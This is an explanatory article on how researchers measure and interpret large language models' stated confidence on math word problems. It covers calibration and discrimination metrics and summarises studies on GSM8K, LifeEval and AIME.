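# Overconfidence of large language models on math word problems

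## What stated confidence is and how it is checked

A large language model's stated confidence is the estimate it writes with its answer, usually as a percentage, when asked how sure it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the idea as "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, and later papers mostly call it "verbalized confidence". They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to put a percentage or a word such as "medium" after its answers to arithmetic questions.

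On school arithmetic, models tend to state 90 to 100 percent confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers call a model overconfident when its average stated confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right.

Math word problems are well suited to studying overconfidence because each has one answer that a program can check. Much of the work uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. People wrote the problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent contain errors that break the problem, so even a flawless solver could score a percentage point or so below 100.

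### One problem and its number

Here is an invented problem of the same kind. A school buys 7 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each. The teachers hand out 96 pencils and divide the rest equally among 6 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get? The correct working is 7 × 24 = 168, then 168 − 96 = 72, then 72 ÷ 6 = 12. Suppose a model skips the subtraction, divides 168 by 6, and writes that the answer is 28 and that it is 98 percent confident. The 98 percent is the model's stated confidence in this wrong answer.

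A prompt is enough to get a model's stated confidence, so the method works even on commercial models that return only text. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried several prompts. The simplest asked for an answer and a confidence, defined as how likely the answer is to be true. Another asked for step-by-step working first. A third asked for several best guesses with a probability for each, and a fourth showed the model its own answer in a new chat and asked how likely it was to be correct. Some of these prompts brought stated confidence closer to the models' real accuracy, so any measurement of it depends on the prompt as well as the model.

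### Three other measures of confidence

Papers also use "confidence" for three quantities that the model does not write down. Each can differ from the 98 percent that the model wrote for the same answer.

**Token probability.** At every step the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A researcher with access to these values can look up the probability of "28" in the pencil answer. It may well be 0.99, but that is little evidence that the answer is right, because the model has already written "168 ÷ 6 =" and 28 is the obvious continuation. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, a study that includes GSM8K, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) note that an answer can be very probable given faulty working. They therefore separate measures that use only the answer's tokens from measures that average over the whole response, including the working. Lin and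 colleagues raise another problem: a claim can be worded in many ways. "28", "28 pencils" and "twenty-eight" share the probability between them, so each may have a low probability even if the model almost always arrives at 28.

**The probability of "True".** Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They then read off the probability of "(A)", which they call P(True). Ma and colleagues compute it as

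$$p(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}$$

so that any probability on other words drops out. If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the result is 0.75. This is easy to confuse with the fresh-chat prompt of Xiong and colleagues, since both put a finished answer in front of the model and ask about it. With that prompt the model writes a percentage. With P(True) it writes no number at all, and the researcher takes the probability from the computation behind the next word.

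**Agreement among repeated answers.** A model that picks its tokens with some randomness can give different answers to the same question. Xiong and colleagues turn this into a confidence by sampling $M$ further answers and counting the share that match the original:

$$C_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

Here $\tilde{Y}$ is the original answer, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the $i$-th repeat, and the term after the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If ten repeats of the pencil problem give the answer 12 six times, 28 three times and 16 once, the original answer, 28, has an agreement of 0.3, far below the 98 percent confidence the model stated.

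Sampling repeated answers first proved useful for raising accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per problem and kept the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they proposed it as an estimate of uncertainty. This estimate takes many times the computation of a single answer, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because all the samples then agree on a wrong answer.

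### Calibration and overconfidence

The pencil answer alone cannot show that 98 percent is a bad number to write, since a perfectly honest 98 percent still goes wrong one time in fifty. Researchers have to collect many answers and compare the numbers with the results. Confidence is *calibrated* when the two agree. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

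$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

*Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. A model that averages 95 percent confidence and gets 70 percent of its answers right is overconfident by 25 points.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

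$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $M$ is now the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. A perfect score is zero, which means that accuracy equals mean confidence in every bin.

Guo and colleagues make the bins equally wide, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of answers in each. With equally wide bins, if nearly every stated confidence on a set of word problems is between 90 and 100 percent, nearly every answer falls in the top bin, and the ECE is roughly the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

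The formula also discards the sign of each gap, so an ECE above zero can mix overconfidence in some bins with underconfidence in others, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024), which reports some of the first measurements of stated confidence on GSM8K, adds a "net calibration error" that keeps the sign. This measure subtracts confidence from accuracy, so overconfidence appears as a negative number.

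### Discrimination

Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs more than confidence that is correct on average. Confidence should also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and *discrimination* is the degree to which it is. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, given one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

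Only the order of the numbers matters to the AUROC. Halving every confidence leaves it unchanged, although the calibration may be ruined.

The *Brier score* responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

where $c_j$ is the confidence in answer $j$ and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The 98 percent on the wrong pencil answer costs 0.98², or about 0.96, while the same number on a right answer costs 0.0004. Writing 50 percent every time gives 0.25 whatever the results. In expectation, a forecaster gets the lowest score by stating the true probability.

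### Ten answers at 98 percent

The invented example in the table shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. In the first two rows, a model answers ten problems and writes 98 percent as its confidence in each answer. It gets nine right in the first row and three in the second. In the third row, a different model also gets nine right, but it writes 96 percent for each correct answer and 44 percent for its one mistake.

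| Ten answers | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 98%, nine right | 90% | 98% | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.5 |
| All at 98%, three right | 30% | 98% | 0.68 | 0.672 | 0.5 |
| Nine right at 96%, one wrong at 44% | 90% | 90.8% | 0.08 | 0.021 | 1 |

The gap grows from 8 points in the first row to 68 in the second, although the model states the same confidence after every problem. Only the share of right answers has changed, and harder problems would be enough to lower it. The AUROC is 0.5 in both rows because right and wrong answers all have the same stated confidence. A system that answers only when confidence passes some threshold would therefore give all ten answers or none.

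The first and third rows have the same ECE, even though the stated confidence perfectly separates the mistake from the correct answers in the third row and gives no information about individual answers in the first. The first model could reduce its ECE to zero by writing 90 percent every time, but its AUROC would stay at 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE.

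The Brier score differs between the first and third rows, and a standard decomposition shows why. The score equals the calibration error, minus a term called resolution, plus a term that depends only on accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. The first row has only one confidence level, so its resolution is zero and its score is 0.0064 − 0 + 0.09. The third row's score is 0.0208 − 0.09 + 0.09, which is lower because its higher resolution outweighs its larger calibration error.

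*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found the same thing in real measurements. It compared stated confidence with a measure taken from inside the model, on questions about images. For one model on clean images, the calibration plots of the two measures looked alike, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal measure. These were small models and the task was not mathematics, but the same arithmetic applies to any number that barely varies.

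*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that agreement among answers would have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest. The prediction failed, with ECEs of 0.043 for agreement, 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.037 for an internal signal, which are too close to rank. Agreement still had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The ECE comparison is slightly inexact because each signal's pooled figure covers a different set of questions.

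AUROC also has a weakness on easy problems, where models make few mistakes. Each pair it compares contains one right and one wrong answer, so when a model gets about 90 of 100 questions right, the score depends heavily on its confidence in the ten or so wrong answers.

### How developers train the models

Developers train a language model in stages, and explanations of overconfidence point to different stages. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, from a very large collection of writing. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on examples of requests with suitable responses, so that it answers a question where a base model might add more questions. In *reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people compare responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* uses an automatic check instead of people and rewards responses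 whose final answer is right. Developers train a *reasoning model*, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long working before it answers. All training after the base stage is called *post-training*.

The studies above tested models from different points in this sequence. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Xiong and colleagues mostly tested the chat models of 2023, which had been through post-training. In their 2026 experiments, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write their working, then the answer, then their confidence, so the stated confidence can depend on everything written before it.

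## Stated confidence on grade-school word problems

The early measurements of stated confidence on word problems were made in 2023, on chat models that newer ones have since replaced. Most of the numbers come from two studies. In a small test by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, the two OpenAI models gave 100 percent confidence for nearly every answer. Xiong and colleagues tried more prompts on more datasets, and in one condition GPT-4's confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

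### One hundred problems in December 2023

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro gave 100 randomly chosen GSM8K problems to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA-2-70b and Google's PaLM 2. Each model went through the set once. The researchers first told the model that it would get 100 math word problems and asked it to give each answer with its confidence, from 0 to 100%, in parentheses. They also instructed it, "do not provide any intermediate steps that lead to the answer". They then presented the problems one at a time, repeating the instructions every ten problems because the models otherwise tended to overlook parts of them.

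| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Net calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.0% | 99.8% | −6.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 99.8% | −74.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 43.0% | 94.7% | −51.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 56.0% | 99.6% | −43.6 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have the same mean confidence, although GPT-4 got 93 problems right and GPT-3.5 got 25. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro describe GPT-4 as well calibrated on this task but ask whether that is only a by-product of its accuracy. It probably is, given that the two models were equally confident.

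With a sample of 100, the 95 percent margin of error on these accuracies is between 5 and 10 points either way, so GPT-4's overconfidence of 6.8 points is barely distinguishable from zero. The other three gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

The last column, the net calibration error, is the ECE without the absolute value:

$$\text{NCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}$$

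The second equality holds because each bin is weighted by its number of answers, so the sum gives back the overall averages however the bins are drawn. The published paper prints the formula with the number of bins as the divisor. Groot's *Confidence is Key*, a bachelor thesis on the same experiments, divides by the number of answers, which is the version that reproduces the table. Overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others, so one of the published paper's invented examples has a net error of zero but an ECE of 60 points.

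GPT-4's ECE was 7.2 points, slightly more than the net error of 6.8 in the table. Groot also gives the largest gap in any single bin, which was 20 points for GPT-4 and 80 for GPT-3.5. Together with the mean confidences of 99.8 percent, these figures fit 99 answers at 100 percent confidence and one at 80 percent for each model. GPT-4's 80 percent answer was right, so that bin was 20 points underconfident, which raised the ECE above the net error. GPT-3.5's was wrong, so its bin was 80 points overconfident.

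This reconstruction also gives the AUROC, which the study did not report. All 25 of GPT-3.5's right answers had 100 percent confidence. Each ties with 74 of the 75 wrong answers and ranks above the other, so the AUROC is (74 × 0.5 + 1) / 75, or 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.49 for GPT-4, so neither model's stated confidence was useful for finding its mistakes.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also tested whether the confidence and accuracy of the bins were correlated. On math problems, the coefficient was −1.0 for GPT-4 and 1.0 for the other three models. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each filled only two bins, and two points always lie on a straight line, so their coefficients had to be 1 or −1. The p-value is therefore 1.0 for both, and it is also 1.0 for PaLM 2. LLaMA-2-70b's p-value is 0.0072, which requires at least three filled bins and suggests that the model was more accurate where it was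 more confident. However, the test gives a bin with one answer the same weight as a bin with ninety. The paper attributes the high p-values to the small number of bins that contained data.

### The ban on written working

GPT-3.5's 25 percent is a poor score even for 2023, probably mostly because the prompt banned intermediate steps. Xiong and colleagues also forbade any explanation in their simplest prompt, and GPT-3.5 got 28 percent of GSM8K right. When they let it work step by step, it got 80.3 percent. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they published GSM8K. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the problems, and it solved 20.6 percent of the test set with written steps but 5.2 percent when trained to give only the answer.

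The 75-point gap thus applies to GPT-3.5 doing several steps of arithmetic without writing anything down, not to ordinary use, where it would normally have shown its working. It is still a failure of stated confidence, because the model wrote 100 percent even without the written working that was the main reason it did well on these problems.

Asking the problems in a single conversation could also have made the confidence values more similar. The researchers seem to have done this, since they mention opening a new chat for every question only in their image task. If so, each model's context contained its earlier answers, nearly all marked 100 percent, and language models readily continue patterns in their context. Xiong and colleagues put the full instruction and one question in each prompt, and got more varied confidence values.

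### Problems from the training split

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro do not say which part of GSM8K they used, but their 100 problems almost certainly came from the training part. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* gives 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro list the numbers of their problems, and 75 of those numbers are too high for the test part. The highest is 7,457. If the sample had come from both parts joined end to end, about 15 of the numbers should have been above 7,472, but none were.

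This matters most for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in the model's training data, so any single problem "may or may not have been seen". GPT-4 may therefore have been trained on a number of the 100 problems and their solutions.

If GPT-4 saw GSM8K problems during training, that would help explain why it scored as well without written working as with it. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro measured 93.0 percent without working, and OpenAI reports 92.0 percent with it. Under the answer-only prompt of Xiong and colleagues, however, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 on GSM8K, which means its accuracy was at most 69 percent if it was overconfident throughout. The two studies may also have used different versions of GPT-4, and neither tested for memorised answers, so the cause is unknown. If memorisation did raise the 93.0 percent score, GPT-4's overconfidence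 on new problems under Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's prompt would be well above 7 points.

OpenAI's statement concerns GPT-4 only. Whatever the other three models had seen of GSM8K, it did not get them past 56 percent.

### The same models on movie reviews

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also asked the four models to label 100 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, again with a confidence between 0 and 100%. The results look quite different from those on the word problems.

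| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Net calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 78.5% | +13.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.0% | 76.9% | +0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 91.0% | 80.6% | +10.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 90.0% | 79.4% | +10.6 |

Three of the four models were clearly underconfident, and GPT-3.5 was close to calibrated. Groot reports that most of the individual confidence values were between 70 and 80 percent, so these models did not give every answer the same high confidence.

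Stated confidence apparently depended on the kind of task, and it did not follow accuracy. GPT-4 was about equally accurate on reviews and math problems, but its mean confidence was 21 points higher on the math problems. The other three models were much less accurate on math but more confident. PaLM 2's accuracy fell from 90 percent on reviews to 56 percent on math problems, while its confidence rose from 79 percent to nearly 100 percent.

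The comparison is imperfect because the review sentences came in batches of up to five, while the math problems came one at a time. Whether a sentence is positive is also partly a matter of opinion, unlike the answer to a math problem. A model might have learned from human writing that people hedge about tone but not about arithmetic. The study was not designed to test this possibility.

The models were also highly confident in a third task, which involved no arithmetic. They had to label each word of a sentence as part of the name of a person, organisation or place, or as none of these. GPT-4 averaged 97.9 percent confidence and 95.3 percent accuracy, while GPT-3.5 averaged 95.5 percent confidence and 82.7 percent accuracy. Models can also state very low confidence. When Groot and Valdenegro-Toro showed GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a photograph of a large flock and asked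 how many birds there were, it declined to count them and gave its confidence as 0 percent.

### Five models and a plainer prompt

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Meta's earlier LLaMA. The eight datasets covered subjects including business ethics and law. Two of them, GSM8K and SVAMP, consisted of math word problems, with SVAMP made up of simple variations on arithmetic word problems. The figures below come from the basic prompt, which did not allow the models to explain their answers.

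Most of the stated values were multiples of 5 between 80 and 100 percent. Xiong and colleagues note that people express confidence in the same round figures and suggest that the models may be imitating them. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro found a narrower range on math problems, with almost all values between 90 and 100 percent, so the exact range depends on the prompt and the model.

| Model | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC | SVAMP ECE | SVAMP AUROC |
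|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Every model is better calibrated on SVAMP, and the ECE falls by half or more for all but Vicuna. However, the AUROC stays about the same or gets worse. One would expect this if the models got more of the SVAMP problems right while stating much the same confidence as before.

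GPT-4's 0.81 on GSM8K is the exception in the table. The model was badly overconfident on these problems, but a user could still have used its stated confidence to decide which answers to check first. On SVAMP the figure drops to 0.57, but this figure is less reliable because GPT-4 probably made few mistakes there.

### What other prompts changed

Asking for step-by-step working made the largest difference to the ECE, which fell from 0.66 to 0.10 for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Without it, accuracy was 28 percent, and an ECE of 0.66 implies a mean confidence of about 94 percent, since Xiong and colleagues found accuracy well below confidence in every bin. With it, accuracy was 80.3 percent, and an ECE of 0.10 allows a mean confidence of about 90 percent at most. Accuracy rose by 52 points while confidence, if anything, fell slightly. The model became better calibrated because it became better at math,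 as Xiong and colleagues conclude.

Discrimination got worse at the same time. GPT-3.5's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. With written working, GPT-4 solved 93.6 percent of the problems and stated 100 percent confidence in every answer. Its ECE was excellent, at 0.064, but because its confidence never varied, its AUROC must have been 0.5, down from 0.81 with the answer-only prompt. A reader who saw only the calibration figures would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 had become much better at recognizing its own mistakes.

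Asking GPT-3.5 for several best guesses, each with a probability, gave a lower ECE on GSM8K than the basic prompt did. Greater accuracy cannot explain this, because accuracy was slightly lower, at 22.8 percent. The paper reports this ECE as 0.196 in one table and 0.398 in another, without explaining the difference. Even if the larger value is correct, mean confidence was at most about 63 percent, some 30 points below its level under the basic prompt. Dividing belief among several answers evidently lowered the model's stated confidence, but that confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60 depending on the table.

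Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 state a confidence for each step of its working, and multiplied these to get a confidence in the result:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

If a model states 95 percent confidence in each of five steps, multiplying these gives an overall confidence of 77 percent. On GSM8K, this method had an accuracy of 76.2 percent, an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.60. It was worse calibrated than ordinary step-by-step working, which had an ECE of 0.10. It is unclear from the ECE whether multiplying lowered confidence too far and left the model underconfident.

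Telling the model that it was confident or cautious had almost no effect. Xiong and colleagues began the step-by-step prompt with "You are a confident GPT" in one run and "You are a cautious GPT" in another. The distributions of stated confidence were nearly the same, and the ECE was 0.27 with the confident prompt and 0.28 with the cautious one. No prompt was always best across the five datasets in the prompt comparison. Showing the model its own answer in a new chat improved results most consistently for GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

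### Whether wrong answers get the same number

Researchers often sum up these results by saying that models state high confidence regardless of correctness. This can mean that models are also highly confident in their wrong answers or, more strongly, that they are equally confident in right and wrong answers. The evidence for the weaker claim is solid, since in both studies a model asked for a single answer to a GSM8K problem usually stated confidence of 80 percent or more, including when it was wrong, and the average error was large wherever accuracy was low.

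The stronger reading, that models are as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, depends on the model and the prompt. It is true of GPT-4 with written working, and virtually true of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in December 2023. Under the answer-only prompt, it is nearly true of GPT-3 and Vicuna but false of GPT-4. It does not fit GPT-3.5 very well under that prompt, because an AUROC of 0.65 means that wrong answers tended to get somewhat lower confidence. For these 2023 models, stated confidence on word problems was always too high on average and usually close to useless for picking out errors.

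Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on GPT-3, which made those probabilities available. When GPT-3 wrote out its working, it solved 52.3 percent of GSM8K problems, and the AUROC was 0.50 for its stated confidence and 0.58 for the probability of the answer's tokens. When it was prompted for several guesses, its accuracy was only 11.5 percent, and the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.69 respectively. In both cases, token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did, but still not well.

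### Repeated sampling on the same problems

Agreement among repeated answers did much better. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve each GSM8K problem five times with written working and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. They tried three ways to vary the answers: relying on the model's own randomness, rewording the question, and adding a misleading hint, such as a claim that a teacher had given a different answer. They reasoned that a model that can solve the problem should keep its answer despite the hint.

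| Source of confidence, GPT-3.5 on GSM8K | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Agreement, model's own randomness | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Agreement, misleading hints | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, reworded questions | 0.35 | 0.74 |

An AUROC of 0.93 means that GPT-3.5's wrong answers mostly changed from one attempt to the next, yet its stated confidence barely reflected this. Rewording the question was the worst of the three methods and gave much poorer calibration than stated confidence did.

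This method works unusually well on word problems. On professional law questions, repeated sampling with the model's own randomness raised the AUROC only from 0.52 to 0.66, and it barely helped on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Xiong and colleagues also found that the gains flatten as the number of samples grows.

They also tried to combine the two signals by weighting each repeated answer by the confidence stated with it:

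$$C_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\} \times C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i}$$

If every $C_i$ is the same, they cancel and the formula returns plain agreement. This nearly happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.925 with the weights and 0.927 without. Across the five datasets the weighted version was slightly ahead on average, so stated confidence may add a little on other tasks. With GPT-4 and the prompt for several guesses, weighting by stated confidence lowered the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.84 for agreement alone to 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

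## Newer models and harder mathematics

Small open models released in 2025 solve about 94 to 96 percent of GSM8K. If a model states 95 to 100 percent confidence after every answer, its average confidence on GSM8K will therefore roughly match its accuracy, even if it would state the same confidence on problems it could not solve. To find out whether newer models are still overconfident, researchers need questions that the models often get wrong.

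### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trace the effect to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and favour a statistical explanation. Harder questions lower accuracy directly, but confidence falls by less because it is only a noisy signal of accuracy.

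Suppose that mean confidence $c$ depends on accuracy $a$ along a straight line, $c = k + ba$, where $b$ is the number of points confidence falls when accuracy falls by one point. Overconfidence is then

$$c - a = k - (1-b)\,a$$

If $b$ is 1, overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty. If $b$ is 0, confidence is constant, so each one-point drop in accuracy raises overconfidence by one point. For values in between, a model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, switching where its accuracy equals $k/(1-b)$.

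Xiong and colleagues found that writing out its working made GPT-3.5 far more accurate on GSM8K but no more confident, which puts $b$ close to 0.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues gave six question sets to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. None of the sets consists of math word problems. The study was preregistered, but its comparison of the sets by difficulty was post hoc.

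Mean confidence was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent. Weighting every question equally in the paper's per-model tables gives about 81 percent confidence and 72 percent accuracy, so the levels are uncertain, but the gap is nine points either way. The table below averages those per-model results over the 11 models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
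| SciQ, science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN, reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval, predicted age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval, judging a given answer | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The two easiest sets show underconfidence and the other four show overconfidence. But overconfidence does not rise perfectly with difficulty, and the sets also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability.

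For the 1-year range, the models' mean confidence was 34.2 percent and the actual probability was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year range, mean confidence was 80.5 percent and the actual probability was 92.0 percent. Confidence therefore rose 46 points while the actual probability rose 82, so $b$ is about 0.56. If the relationship between these two results were linear, overconfidence would turn into underconfidence at an actual probability of about 66 percent.

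The logic puzzles are the study's closest task to mathematics, since they take several steps and have one right answer. Four models solved 95 to 97 percent of them. The other seven solved 29 to 45 percent, with mean confidence between 64 and 90 percent. GPT-4o, for example, got 36 percent right and averaged 86 percent confidence. These figures cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those for which every model gave a usable response.

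These results also raise doubts about how the study groups its models. It classifies Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning models, but both solved fewer than half of the puzzles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified as a chat model, solved 96.5 percent. The two Claude models can answer with or without extended reasoning, and they probably answered without it here.

With that caution, the reasoning models' confidence varied much more with difficulty on LifeEval than the chat models' did. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, which gives a slope of roughly $1-b$. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so that model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

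Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found that about 71 percent of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from OpenAI's o3, clearly used specific table values. But memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because the check found almost no such use by the two Claude Sonnet models, which had slopes of 0.18 and 0.33.

The chat models also rounded more. On LifeEval, 91.4 percent of their confidence values were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1 percent for the reasoning models. The reasoning models ranged from 18 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 98.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 rounded only 29 percent of its values on LifeEval but 96.5 percent on the logic puzzles. It may have calculated the finer LifeEval values from life tables, in which case they are weak evidence of how it would report confidence in an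 answer to a math problem.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found a related pattern in four reasoning models on five other sets of questions. Each model tended to have a higher ECE on sets where its accuracy was lower. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four. An overconfident model whose confidence follows the straight line above has a correlation of −1 for any $b$ below 1, so a correlation of −1 does not mean that confidence was constant.

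It is unclear whether the underconfidence on easy questions carries over to mathematics. The models in the table averaged 82 percent confidence on the reading questions. GPT-4 with written working was about as accurate on GSM8K, but it stated 100 percent confidence after every problem. The question format may explain part of this difference. On the multiple-choice sets, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, and the probabilities had to add up to 1, whereas a word problem has no list of options to divide probability among.

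### Competition problems

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. Its answers are whole numbers, and its problems are far harder than those of GSM8K. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran each model five times on the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. Every model had to reason step by step and then give an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 percent.

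The study compares models that share a starting point but differ in their post-training. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models answer in the ordinary way. DeepSeek made the "R1-Distill" versions in the table by training Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples, 600,000 of which contained long reasoning written by one of its reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a similar, much larger pair, though R1 is not a direct continuation of V3.

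| Model | Type | AIME accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 11.3% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 46.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 65.7% | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction-tuned | 23.0% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 68.0% | 0.14 | 0.94 |

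The instruction-tuned models are as overconfident here as the 2023 models were on GSM8K when they answered without written working. Qwen2.5-32B solved fewer than one problem in ten, and its ECE implies a mean confidence of about 85 percent.

The reasoning models look far better calibrated, but much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. A model's mean confidence can be no higher than the sum of its accuracy and ECE, and it equals that sum if the model was overconfident in every bin. For all six models, the sum is between 80 and 90 percent. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could have stated slightly higher confidence on average than Qwen2.5-32B and still had a much lower ECE, because its accuracy was 56 percentage points higher. On a set where it solved only one problem in ten, it might look just as poorly calibrated as Qwen2.5-32B.

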